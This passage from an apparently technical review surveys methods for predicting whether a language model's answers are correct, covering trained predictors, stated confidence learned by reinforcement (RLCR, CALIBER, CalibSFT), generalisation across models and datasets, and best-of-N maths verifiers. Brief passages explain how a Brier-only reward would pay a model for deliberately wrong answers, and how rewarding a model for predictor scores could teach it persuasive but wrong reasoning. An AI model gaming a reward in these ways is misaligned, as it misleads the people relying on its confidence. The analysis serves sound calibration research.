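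A trained predictor adds more for some target models than others. Phi-3-mini's own P(True) had an AUROC of 0.643 on MMLU, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on its answers. For Qwen3-32B, a stronger model that can reason before answering, the figures were 0.861 and 0.876, and its own P(True) had an ECE of only 0.074. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama3-70B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.584. A developer should therefore measure the target model's own P(True) on a few hundred labelled answers before collecting a larger set. If it works as well as Qwen3-32B's, training a predictor may not be worthwhile.

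### Whether a model has special knowledge of its own correctness

Using a model to judge itself would make particular sense if it had information about its own answers that other models lack, such as an internal signal that it is guessing. To test this, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own correctness and each other's. The predictors saw either the question and the target model's response or the question alone. Accuracy here means how often the predictor correctly judged whether the target model was right.

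| Predictor | Target model | Accuracy, with response | AUROC, with response | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.782 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.776 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.831 | 0.763 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.844 | 0.784 | 0.828 | 0.732 |

When Qwen could see Llama's responses, it judged whether they were correct much more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's wider knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama. A judge that knows the right answer can check whether the response matches it.

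Removing the responses takes away that advantage, and the two models then predicted Llama's correctness about equally well. Their accuracies, 0.782 and 0.776, are weak evidence of this because always predicting that Llama is right would score about 0.783. Their AUROCs are more informative and are also nearly equal.

Qwen may still be a better predictor in general, which could hide a small advantage for self-prediction. Comparing the average of the two self-predictions with the average of the two cross-predictions cancels out any general difference between the models. With the responses, the self-predictions average an AUROC of 0.813 and the cross-predictions 0.830. With questions only, the self-predictions average higher, at 0.755 compared with 0.743. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, the self- and cross-prediction averages are 0.783 and 0.797 with responses, and 0.729 and 0.720 without them.

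These differences are small given the standard error of roughly 0.01 on each AUROC, but the pattern makes sense. A model may have a slight advantage in predicting which questions it will get wrong, then lose that advantage when it is shown its own answer and judges it plausible.

In other comparisons, a stronger model judged answers better than the model that wrote them. Without further training, Qwen3-8B gave the best AUROC on answers from all five models that Xiao and colleagues tested, including itself. A fine-tuned Gemma3-4B correctly classified 68.7% of its own answers as right or wrong, while Gemma3-27B correctly classified 83.1% of them. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

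In a few comparisons, models predicted their own correctness slightly better than other models did. When the predictors saw only the questions, Mistral-7B predicted its own correctness with an accuracy of 0.686, compared with 0.681 for the best of three other models. Gemma3-27B reached 0.791 when predicting its own correctness, compared with 0.784 for both Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. Differences this small could be due to chance. When the predictors could see Gemma's responses, Qwen2.5-72B was more accurate than Gemma, at 0.849 compared with 0.825.

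#### The best evidence for special knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues took two models with similar ability but different pretraining data and trained them to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why most tests would miss such an effect. In the paper's experiments, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. If Gemma has an internal signal that it will answer a question wrongly, that signal will usually predict Llama's failure too. Gemma can therefore match Llama at predicting Llama's correctness, even if each model has information about its own correctness that the other lacks.

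Ashuach and colleagues trained simple probes on the hidden states that Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B compute while reading a question. Each probe predicted whether a target model would answer correctly, using either that model's own hidden states or another model's. They then tested the probes only on questions that just one of the two models answered correctly.

On the full test sets, probes using a model's own states had no reliable advantage over outside probes. On the questions where the models differed, they did better in all nine combinations of three target models and three factual datasets, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect AUROC. They had no advantage in maths. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which would fit a signal that builds up during factual recall. Adding the larger Qwen-3-32B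 gave broadly similar results, though they were weaker on one factual dataset.

This is good evidence that some model-specific information exists, but it has little practical value. The reported gains imply that, averaged across layers, both kinds of probe had AUROCs between about 0.5 and 0.6 on these questions, so neither was much better than guessing. The test also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage, because a cue that helps them on the 80% of questions where the models agree will mislead them on the remaining 20%. Unlike a correctness predictor, the probes never saw an answer.

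Research on whether models can predict their own behaviour is also divided, though neither of the following results is directly about correctness. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that read a record of their own past behaviour predicted their future behaviour with an average correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, reached 0.28. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from different models did, even when those models were stronger.

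A correctness predictor's accuracy depends far more on the ability of the model it is built from than on whether that model wrote the answers. Developers should fine-tune the strongest model their budget allows, and they may then be able to use the same predictor for several answering models.

### Training the answering model to state its confidence

The main alternative to a separate predictor is to train the answering model to give a reliable probability that its answer is correct. Developers already train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model samples answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake gets the same reward as a hesitant one.

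Damani and colleagues had the model write a confidence q after each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. They call the method RLCR. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the squared-error formula from the section on fine-tuning gives an expected reward of

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

Like a predictor trained on squared error, the model does best by stating the true probability, p, that its answer is correct. Its expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

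Both parts of the reward are necessary. Suppose the model can either give an answer with a 60% chance of being right and state a confidence of 0.6, or give one that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of 0.

| Reward | Honest attempt | Deliberate mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty alone | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness minus cross-entropy | −0.07 | 0 |

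With the Brier penalty alone, the answering model can earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer. Cross-entropy has the same problem even with the correctness term, because its penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh the single point for a right answer. A separate predictor can safely use cross-entropy because it doesn't control the answers.

#### Comparison with a separate predictor

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They also trained a model with the ordinary reward, then fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether that model's answers were right. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets.

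| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward, separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

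RLCR beat the separate predictor on every measure of confidence, with the clearest advantage in AUROC on unfamiliar datasets. Its accuracy was about the same on HotpotQA and slightly higher elsewhere. Its ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still too high for a system that relies on the probabilities. The token probabilities had the best AUROC on HotpotQA despite their poor calibration, so a correction fitted to held-out answers might have made them competitive there.

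Part of RLCR's advantage came from having the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its responses averaged 249 tokens on HotpotQA, compared with 92 for the model with the ordinary reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, its responses fell to 113 tokens. Its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other datasets, slightly worse than the separate predictor's in both cases.

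When Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems instead, the separate predictor did better than RLCR on maths tests. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR, though both had an ECE of 0.10. RLCR matched that AUROC only after a warm-up stage, in which the model learned from 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. The warm-up also reduced accuracy on non-maths datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the model had forgotten some of its earlier abilities.

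#### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model's chance of success can look different after it has worked through a problem. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) therefore train the model to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. If the model solves a problem on six of eight attempts, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 on every attempt, because the model hasn't yet produced anything to distinguish one attempt from another. The target for the second is 1 on the successful attempts and 0 on the failures.

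For each attempt, the reward is

$$R=y+f+\bigl[1-(p_{\text{pre}}-s)^2\bigr]+\bigl[1-(p_{\text{post}}-y)^2\bigr]$$

where s is the share of attempts that succeeded and f is 1 if the response follows the required format. The model gets the other rewards only if the format is right. Training starts with the first confidence alone and adds the correctness and second-confidence rewards later, because the combination was difficult to optimise from the start.

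On a maths benchmark, CALIBER cut a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE by 52.5% relative to the best method with a single stated confidence. It also had the best AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with CALIBER also had the best ECE. These comparisons are with other ways of training stated confidence, so they don't show whether CALIBER would beat a separate predictor. A system could use the first confidence to send a hard question to a stronger model before generating any reasoning.

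#### Why stated confidence can stay bunched

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model actually samples. Wang and colleagues show that the training signal for each value is

$$\pi_i(u_i-J)$$

where π_i is the probability that the model states value i, u_i is the expected reward for doing so, and J is the model's average reward. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 on 99% of attempts and 0.50 on the other 1%. Under a Brier penalty, 0.50 is the better value, but the signal in its favour is only 0.002. If the model stated the two values equally often, the signal would be 0.05, or 25 times as strong.

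Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but didn't raise its AUROC. The model learned to lower its average confidence, but not to tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues' model did learn to rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct, so the problem may depend on the starting model. They started with a base model, which hadn't had the later training that reasoning models receive.

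To fix this, Wang and colleagues add a round of ordinary fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target halfway between its label (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the model's success rate on that question. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, the same as the success rate. Wang and colleagues then choose equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that training covers the whole range.

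The loss has two equally weighted cross-entropy terms. One trains the model on the tokens that state its confidence, using all responses. The other trains it on the reasoning and answer tokens, using only correct responses. The model therefore learns to express low confidence in its mistakes without learning to imitate them.

Starting from CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods, including RLCR, across 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed similar. CalibSFT may avoid the loss of accuracy that followed Damani and colleagues' warm-up because the model learns from its own responses instead of another model's text.

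### Cost, access and the risk of changing the answers

| Option | Access needed to the target model | Extra work for each answer | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One pass | None |
| Stated confidence, untrained | Text only | A short reply, or longer with reasoning | None if requested afterwards |
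| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more answers and comparisons | None |
| Separate predictor | Text only | One pass through a second model | None |
| Confidence trained into the model | Weights | A few tokens, or over 100 with written analysis | Can raise or lower accuracy |

A company that buys access to a commercial model usually can't retrain it with a custom reward, so a separate predictor is often the only option it can train. A separate predictor is also safer for a system already in use, because the company can replace a poor predictor without retesting the answering model.

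A developer who is already training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning has more reason to teach it to give its own confidence. The ordinary reward supplies the correctness labels, and the finished system needs only one model. Kapoor and colleagues list having to switch between two sets of weights as a drawback of their own method. But the developer then has to test each new version's calibration and its accuracy on subjects outside the training data. On the maths benchmarks, the model with the warm-up had the best ECE and an accuracy within a point of the others, and its accuracy loss of about seven points appeared only on the other subjects.

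## Finding out what the predictor has learned and where it fails

A correctness predictor can do well on a test by learning which questions the target model tends to get wrong, or by learning to judge whether a particular answer fits its question. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with listening to a friend who dabbles in many languages. A listener who knew how often she makes mistakes in each language could recognise the language by its sound and estimate the chance of a mistake without understanding her, while one who had learned the language could check what she said.

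The ECE and the AUROC don't separate these two abilities. Suppose half the questions in a test set are easy and half are hard, and the target model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. A predictor that scores every answer to an easy question 0.90 and every answer to a hard one 0.40 is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.77, because 69% of the right answers come from easy questions and 86% of the wrong ones come from hard questions. But it gives the same score to any answer to a given question, including a nonsensical one.

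A system could still use this predictor to decide when to abstain, but not to choose between two answers to the same question. Its scores would also stay the same if an update made the target model worse.

### Training on swapped answers

Kapoor and colleagues' swapped-answer experiment, described earlier, tests how well a predictor can do using only what it knows about the questions. Across three instruction-tuned models, predictors trained on wrong options still learned something useful, but they did much worse than predictors trained on the real answers. Knowing which questions the model tends to get wrong therefore explains part of a predictor's performance, and the rest requires some understanding of the answers.

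The result doesn't show how much of a normal predictor's performance comes from judging the question's difficulty and how much from checking the answer, because the two overlap. Answers to hard questions are more often wrong, so a predictor that only checked answers would also give most of them low scores. Swapping the answers may also have harmed the predictor, because many of the training examples paired a wrong option with the label "right", which would make the model less likely to use its existing knowledge of the subject. Leaving the answer out is a cleaner test.

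### Removing parts of the input

Xiao and colleagues trained three versions of a predictor for Llama3.1-8B on MMLU. One received the question and the full response, one received the question and the letter of the chosen option, and one received only the question.

| What the predictor sees | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full response | 0.792 | 0.017 | 0.857 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.745 | 0.023 | 0.810 |
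| Question only | 0.704 | 0.030 | 0.735 |

All three versions are well calibrated, so a low ECE is no evidence that a predictor is checking answers. AUROC shows the differences better. It is 0.735 with the question alone, 0.810 when the answer letter is added, and 0.857 with the full response. Guessing would give 0.5, so the question alone accounts for about two-thirds of the full predictor's gain over guessing.

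These shares depend on the order in which the parts are removed. For example, a hesitant response can indicate that a question is hard, but the predictor might also be able to detect this from the question alone. Still, each step changes the accuracy by more than four percentage points, which is too large a change to be due to chance with about 3,500 test answers.

### What the rest of the response adds

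Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain from the full response to its phrasing, such as "I believe the answer is 4" rather than a plain "4". But the responses often included reasoning, so the predictor might instead have detected a wrong step or a false statement, and their experiment doesn't separate the effect of phrasing from that of content.

A wrong step is evidence of a wrong answer however the model phrases it, but hesitant wording is useful only while the target model keeps using it when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose 30% of a model's answers contain a hedge and half of those are right, while 85% of the others are right. A predictor that relies on hedges would learn to output 0.50 and 0.85. If someone then prompts the model to sound confident, the hedges disappear and every answer gets 0.85, although only 74.5% are right. The predictor is then overconfident by about 10 percentage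 points and can no longer rank the answers.

A target model could therefore give wrong answers that sound right, and some judges are easily misled by them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study in which one model questions another about its answers, describes a judge based on Gemini Flash-Lite that raised challenges but accepted any confident-sounding reply. That judge had not been trained to judge correctness, so a trained predictor might do better.

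The risk is greatest if developers reward the target model for high predictor scores, since the model may learn to sound persuasive more easily than to answer correctly. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, keep their scores out of training because they use features of the model's written reasoning to correct them, and rewarding the model for those scores would encourage misleading reasoning. Developers can test their predictor by rewriting a few hundred wrong answers in a more confident tone and comparing the scores before and after.

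### Predicting success from the question alone

Before Xiao and colleagues' experiments, Kadavath and colleagues had trained models to predict success without seeing an answer. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. It is available before the model generates anything, like the first confidence in CALIBER.

Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer to the language model and fine-tuned the whole model with it, applying the loss only at the end of the question. For each trivia question, the target model produced 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Cross-entropy is then lowest when the output is 0.67, the model's success rate on that question.

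Despite its name, P(IK) measures the chance of success, which isn't always the same as knowledge. The AI researcher Owain Evans suggested the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. If the model picked at random, it would be right about 75% of the time.

Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of their 52-billion-parameter model on trivia only, and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. They trained neither on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

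| Test | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were poor. It did worse on story completion, where it gave nearly every question a low score. Its Brier score there was 0.431, well above the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. Its scores were too low on most of the new tasks. Training on four tasks fixed this for those tasks, but it made the predictor overconfident on GSM8K, where it had been underconfident. The GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should because the language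 model got most of the problems wrong, so low scores were usually close to correct.

P(IK) rose when a question came with relevant information. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised it to 78%, although the training questions came without articles.

Hints for GSM8K problems had a similar effect. Correct hints raised P(IK), and more complete ones generally raised it further. Hints from unrelated problems lowered it. Kadavath and colleagues also used the model's reasoning from failed attempts as hints. These raised P(IK), but by less than correct hints did, which is further evidence that plausible reasoning can raise a score without being right.

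### One predictor for several target models

If some questions are hard for most language models, one predictor should be able to learn from several models' mistakes. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers from eight models: five Qwen models, two Llama models and Gemma3-27B. They compared this predictor with eight others, each trained on one model's answers.

On MMLU, the eight-model predictor's average accuracy was 0.829, compared with 0.807 for the single-model predictors. It was more accurate for all eight target models, but its average ECE was almost the same, at 0.024 compared with 0.026. On TriviaQA, its average accuracy was 0.865, compared with 0.844 for the single-model predictors, and it was less accurate for only one target model, Llama3-70B.

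A gain of two points is useful because the baseline is already high. Predicting that all of Gemma3-27B's answers are right would give an accuracy of 0.788. The single-model predictor for Gemma scored only 0.798, while the eight-model predictor scored 0.836.

The comparison favours the eight-model predictor because all the predictors made one pass through their data, so it trained on eight times as many examples as any single-model predictor. When Xiao and colleagues trained the single-model predictor for Llama3.1-8B for longer, its accuracy was 0.822, slightly above the eight-model predictor's 0.820 after one pass. Training the eight-model predictor for longer too raised its accuracy to 0.845 and its AUROC to 0.912, compared with an AUROC of 0.894 for the longer-trained single-model predictor. The eight-model predictor's ECE was higher, at 0.035 compared with 0.023. Using several models'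 answers therefore helps, but some of the original gain came from extra training.

#### Why several models help

When Xiao and colleagues added the chosen letter to the question, accuracy rose by 7 points for the eight-model predictor and 4 for the single-model one. They suggest that the eight-model predictor is particularly good at using its own knowledge to check answers. The AUROC doesn't support this explanation, because it rose by a similar amount for both, 0.071 for the eight-model predictor and 0.075 for the single-model one.

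The eight-model predictor did better even when it was given only the question, with an AUROC of 0.781 compared with 0.735. This is probably because eight labels for each training question give a better indication of which kinds of question are hard for language models in general. In support of this, Xiao and colleagues found that the target models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than 5 points in 10 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

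Knowing which model wrote the answer made less difference. For the version that saw only the question and letter, removing the model names from the training examples lowered accuracy from 0.789 to 0.763, but AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Xiao and colleagues left the full responses out of this test because the predictor could have recognised a model by its style.

#### Models it never saw

The eight-model predictor also worked on two models whose answers were not in its training data. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.877 and 0.876. The ECE was below 0.03 for both models.

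A developer could therefore replace the target model without collecting a whole new training set, at least if the questions stay similar. The Phi-3-mini result is stronger evidence for this than the Qwen3-32B result, because five of the eight training models were related to Qwen3-32B. Neither result shows that a predictor based on an 8-billion-parameter model could work on a target model far stronger than the ones it was tested on.

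### New datasets

Changing the questions hurt the predictor's performance more than changing the target model did. Xiao and colleagues tested the eight-model predictor trained on MMLU using Llama3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, which has no answer options. They then corrected its scores with a spline (a smooth curve) fitted to 5% of the TriviaQA data, or about 700 answers.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
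|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.827 | 0.155 | 0.839 |
| Single-model predictor trained on TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| Eight-model predictor trained on MMLU | 0.828 | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| The same predictor after correction | 0.844 | 0.031 | 0.896 |

Without any training on TriviaQA, the predictor ranked its answers as well as a predictor trained on that dataset. Some of this success comes from having learned from eight models, because an eight-model predictor trained on TriviaQA did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.905. Changing datasets therefore lowered AUROC by only about 0.01. Calibration worsened much more, but the correction removed most of that error.

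This resembles what happened with P(IK) on arithmetic. The same signs can indicate that one answer is more likely to be right than another across datasets, but how often answers with those signs are right depends on the dataset. A simple correction can fix the probabilities if the predictor still ranks answers well on the new dataset, but it won't help much if the ranking is poor, as it was for P(IK) on story completion.

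Developers need labelled answers from the new dataset even to find out whether there is a problem. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that no method can reliably estimate the ECE without them. For example, a predictor could output exactly the same scores on two sets of questions, with the scores matching the true frequencies in one set and being 0.30 too high in the other. Without labels, the two sets look identical, so any estimate of the ECE must be wrong by at least 0.15 for one of them. Asking another language model to judge the answers doesn't avoid the problem, because its judgements could also be the same for both sets. This is a worst-case result, and a good judge may often be informative, but developers need labels to confirm that it is.

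Training on more datasets helps a predictor rank correct answers above incorrect ones. When Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on both MMLU and TriviaQA, its AUROC improved on both, but its ECE for Llama3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers rose from 0.029 to 0.046. It may therefore still be worth correcting the calibration separately for each dataset. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence predictors consistently improved calibration when they were moved between datasets of the same kind, but not when they were moved between factual recall, logic and maths.

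### New subjects, formats and kinds of question

Kapoor and colleagues got more encouraging results. Their predictor's training data contained almost no social science, but the predictor did about as well on social science questions as on MMLU's other subjects.

They also trained predictors on either multiple-choice or open-ended MMLU answers and tested them on the other format. The predictor with adapters and a worded prompt did almost as well on the new format as on the one it was trained on. Moving from multiple-choice to open-ended answers was harder than the reverse. This fits the removal tests, since a predictor that has only seen answer letters has had no practice judging an answer's wording.

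The test on unanswerable questions used the SelfAware dataset, which mixes them with questions that have known answers. The predictor's probabilities were calibrated for the answerable questions. For the unanswerable ones, it gave lower probabilities than the untrained model did when prompted. This is an improvement, but ideally any definite answer to such a question would get a probability close to zero.

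Code was the hardest test because the training data contained none. Kapoor and colleagues asked three models to solve 62 easy programming problems and counted a solution as correct only if it passed every test case.

| Target model | Right solutions | ECE, untrained prompt | ECE, predictor | AUROC, untrained prompt | AUROC, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
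| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The predictor ranked the solutions better than the untrained prompt did for all three models, although LLaMA-2's AUROC depends on only two correct solutions. The predictor's probabilities were unusable. For LLaMA-2, an ECE of 0.46 means the average score was between about 0.43 and 0.50, although only 3% of the solutions were correct. Temperature scaling on the original question mix didn't prevent this, which again shows the need for labels from the new task.

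### Long reasoning

Most of these results concern short answers or responses of a few hundred tokens. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and there is still little evidence on predictors for solutions that long.

Fedorova and colleagues show how a predictor can be wrong if it ignores the model's reasoning. They calibrated scores for Qwen3-8B's answers within each topic. Among computer-security answers with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, the average score was 0.761, close to the 74.7% of answers that were right. But when the model's reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average score was about 0.76 in both groups, so it was too high for the first and too low for the second, and the errors cancelled when the groups were combined.

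One method for correcting a predictor's scores has a language model label each piece of reasoning for features such as expressing uncertainty or revising an earlier claim. It then repeatedly finds a group of answers and a score level with a large error, and replaces the score with the observed share of right answers. Using these features as well as topic to group the answers lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks.

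#### Separating the reasoning from the question

A signal found during reasoning may only reflect how hard the question is. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe on a model's hidden states after four tokens of reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the model would succeed. Four tokens contain hardly any reasoning, so the probe's predictions probably depended mostly on the question.

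*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested whether signals from inside a reasoning run add predictive value beyond a measure of question difficulty. They produced no detectable gain in AUROC at any point searched from 128 to 2,048 tokens. The study also reproduced an early positive result from previous work, but performance fell to chance in comparisons between attempts at the same problem.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results. When the comparison left out question difficulty, the hidden states looked about three times as useful as they were. On a logic task, they still carried some information about which answers to the same question were correct. For the reasoning model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the probe scored the right answer higher in 57% of 102 pairs, but the 95% interval ran from 46% to 67%, so the result could be chance.

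These three studies concern hidden states partway through an attempt. A predictor that reads the finished solution has more information, including any mistakes in the solution. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would be a good test of those predictors too, because one that uses only the question would score 50%.

#### The largest test so far

In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 solutions from six reasoning models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained more than ten kinds of predictor on questions from ten datasets and tested them on six others, covering maths, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning.

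The best average AUROC was 0.672, from a text encoder that read the whole solution. The best ECE was 0.148, from a predictor that used the structure of the reasoning. Neither is good enough for a system that needs reliable probabilities. More complicated designs didn't consistently beat simpler ones.

These figures probably understate how well a predictor can do. The predictors had at most 3.2 million trainable parameters, and none was a fine-tuned language model as large as the one Xiao and colleagues used. The solutions were also limited to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a current reasoning model. Xiao and colleagues' larger predictor did work on a reasoning model, with an AUROC of 0.877 for Qwen3-32B, but that result is for questions from a benchmark the predictor had trained on.

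Predicting success from the question alone may become less useful as models reason for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict whether GPT-OSS, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, would succeed before it began to answer. The predictions became steadily worse as the effort increased, and more flexible probes declined even faster. Human difficulty ratings also matched the model's predicted difficulty less closely. If a model can try several approaches and correct itself, its success depends more on what happens during the attempt.

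### Questions too hard for the predictor to check

A predictor that can't answer a question may still recognise that the target model often fails on questions of that kind. As evidence, Xiao and colleagues cite the version of their eight-model predictor that saw only the question, which had an accuracy of 0.720, 22 points above a coin toss. Always predicting the more common outcome would also beat a coin toss, so the AUROC of 0.781 is stronger evidence that the question alone carries some useful information. But these were ordinary MMLU questions with the answers hidden, and questions beyond the predictor's knowledge might also be harder for it to sort by difficulty.

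A weaker model can sometimes find a mistake, such as a wrong sign or an invalid step, in a solution to a problem it couldn't have solved itself. *Trust but Verify* used GPT-5.4-mini to question a much larger model about graduate-level chemistry problems, and every answer in the high-confidence group was right. The method worked less well when the larger model was confident in a false belief, because there was no faulty step to find.

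Results on maths competitions are less favourable. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) ranked models using the judgements of a trained verifier, CompassVerifier, and compared this ranking with one based on correct answers. The rank correlation between the two was 0.813 on one competition, but only 0.753 and 0.734 on two harder ones.

None of these studies tests a fine-tuned correctness predictor on long solutions to problems that the predictor can't solve. A developer using a small predictor with one of the strongest current systems would face this situation, so good results on MMLU are weak evidence that the predictor would work there.

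## Training a verifier to rerank sampled maths solutions

A language model that gets a maths problem wrong on one attempt may get it right on another. Best-of-N makes use of this: a generator samples N solutions to one problem, a verifier scores each of them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If each solution is independently right with probability p, the chance that at least one of them is right is

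$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each sampled solution has a 2% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 100 independent samples is correct is about 87%. A perfect verifier would always select a correct sample when there is one, so it would solve the problem 87% of the time, but real verifiers achieve only part of this gain.

### The original recipe

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for most later verifiers. They commissioned 8,500 grade-school word problems with written solutions, now known as GSM8K, and kept about 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, the task is to work out how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kg a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kg a day. A fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters multiplied 5 by 7 and 2 by 7 and answered 49 kg. A system with a generator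 and a verifier of the same size gave the right answer, 147 kg.

The recipe has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the 7,500 training problems for two epochs (passes through the data).
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by its final answer alone. This gives about 750,000 labelled solutions.
3. Train a verifier on them for one epoch, using squared error plus a language-modelling loss.
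4. For each test problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one the verifier scores highest.

The baseline was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for 20 epochs, which gave one greedy answer per problem. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from the model sizes they tested and estimated that this approach would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 model has, to solve 80% of the problems.

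### Why the generator stops early

Training the generator for longer kept improving its greedy answers, but the share of problems with at least one correct solution among 100 samples peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. A model that has seen the same reference solutions many times becomes overconfident, and its samples grow more alike. This violates the formula's assumption that attempts are independent, and it gives the verifier fewer distinct solutions to choose from. Cobbe and colleagues used separate models for the generator and the verifier partly so that they could limit the generator's training.

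The generator also needs to write out its steps. When the researchers fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final number, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

### How the verifier scores a solution

The verifier starts as a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the pretrained model. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one token in the vocabulary for the verdict and added an output head with only two trainable parameters, which scale and shift that token's logit. The remaining logits can still be used to predict text.

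By default, the verifier makes a prediction after every token, and the target is always the label of the whole solution. Squared error is lowest when the prediction after the first t tokens equals

$$P(\text{final answer right}\mid\text{problem, first } t \text{ tokens})$$

so the verifier learns how often a solution that begins this way ends well. At test time, only the score after the last token counts.

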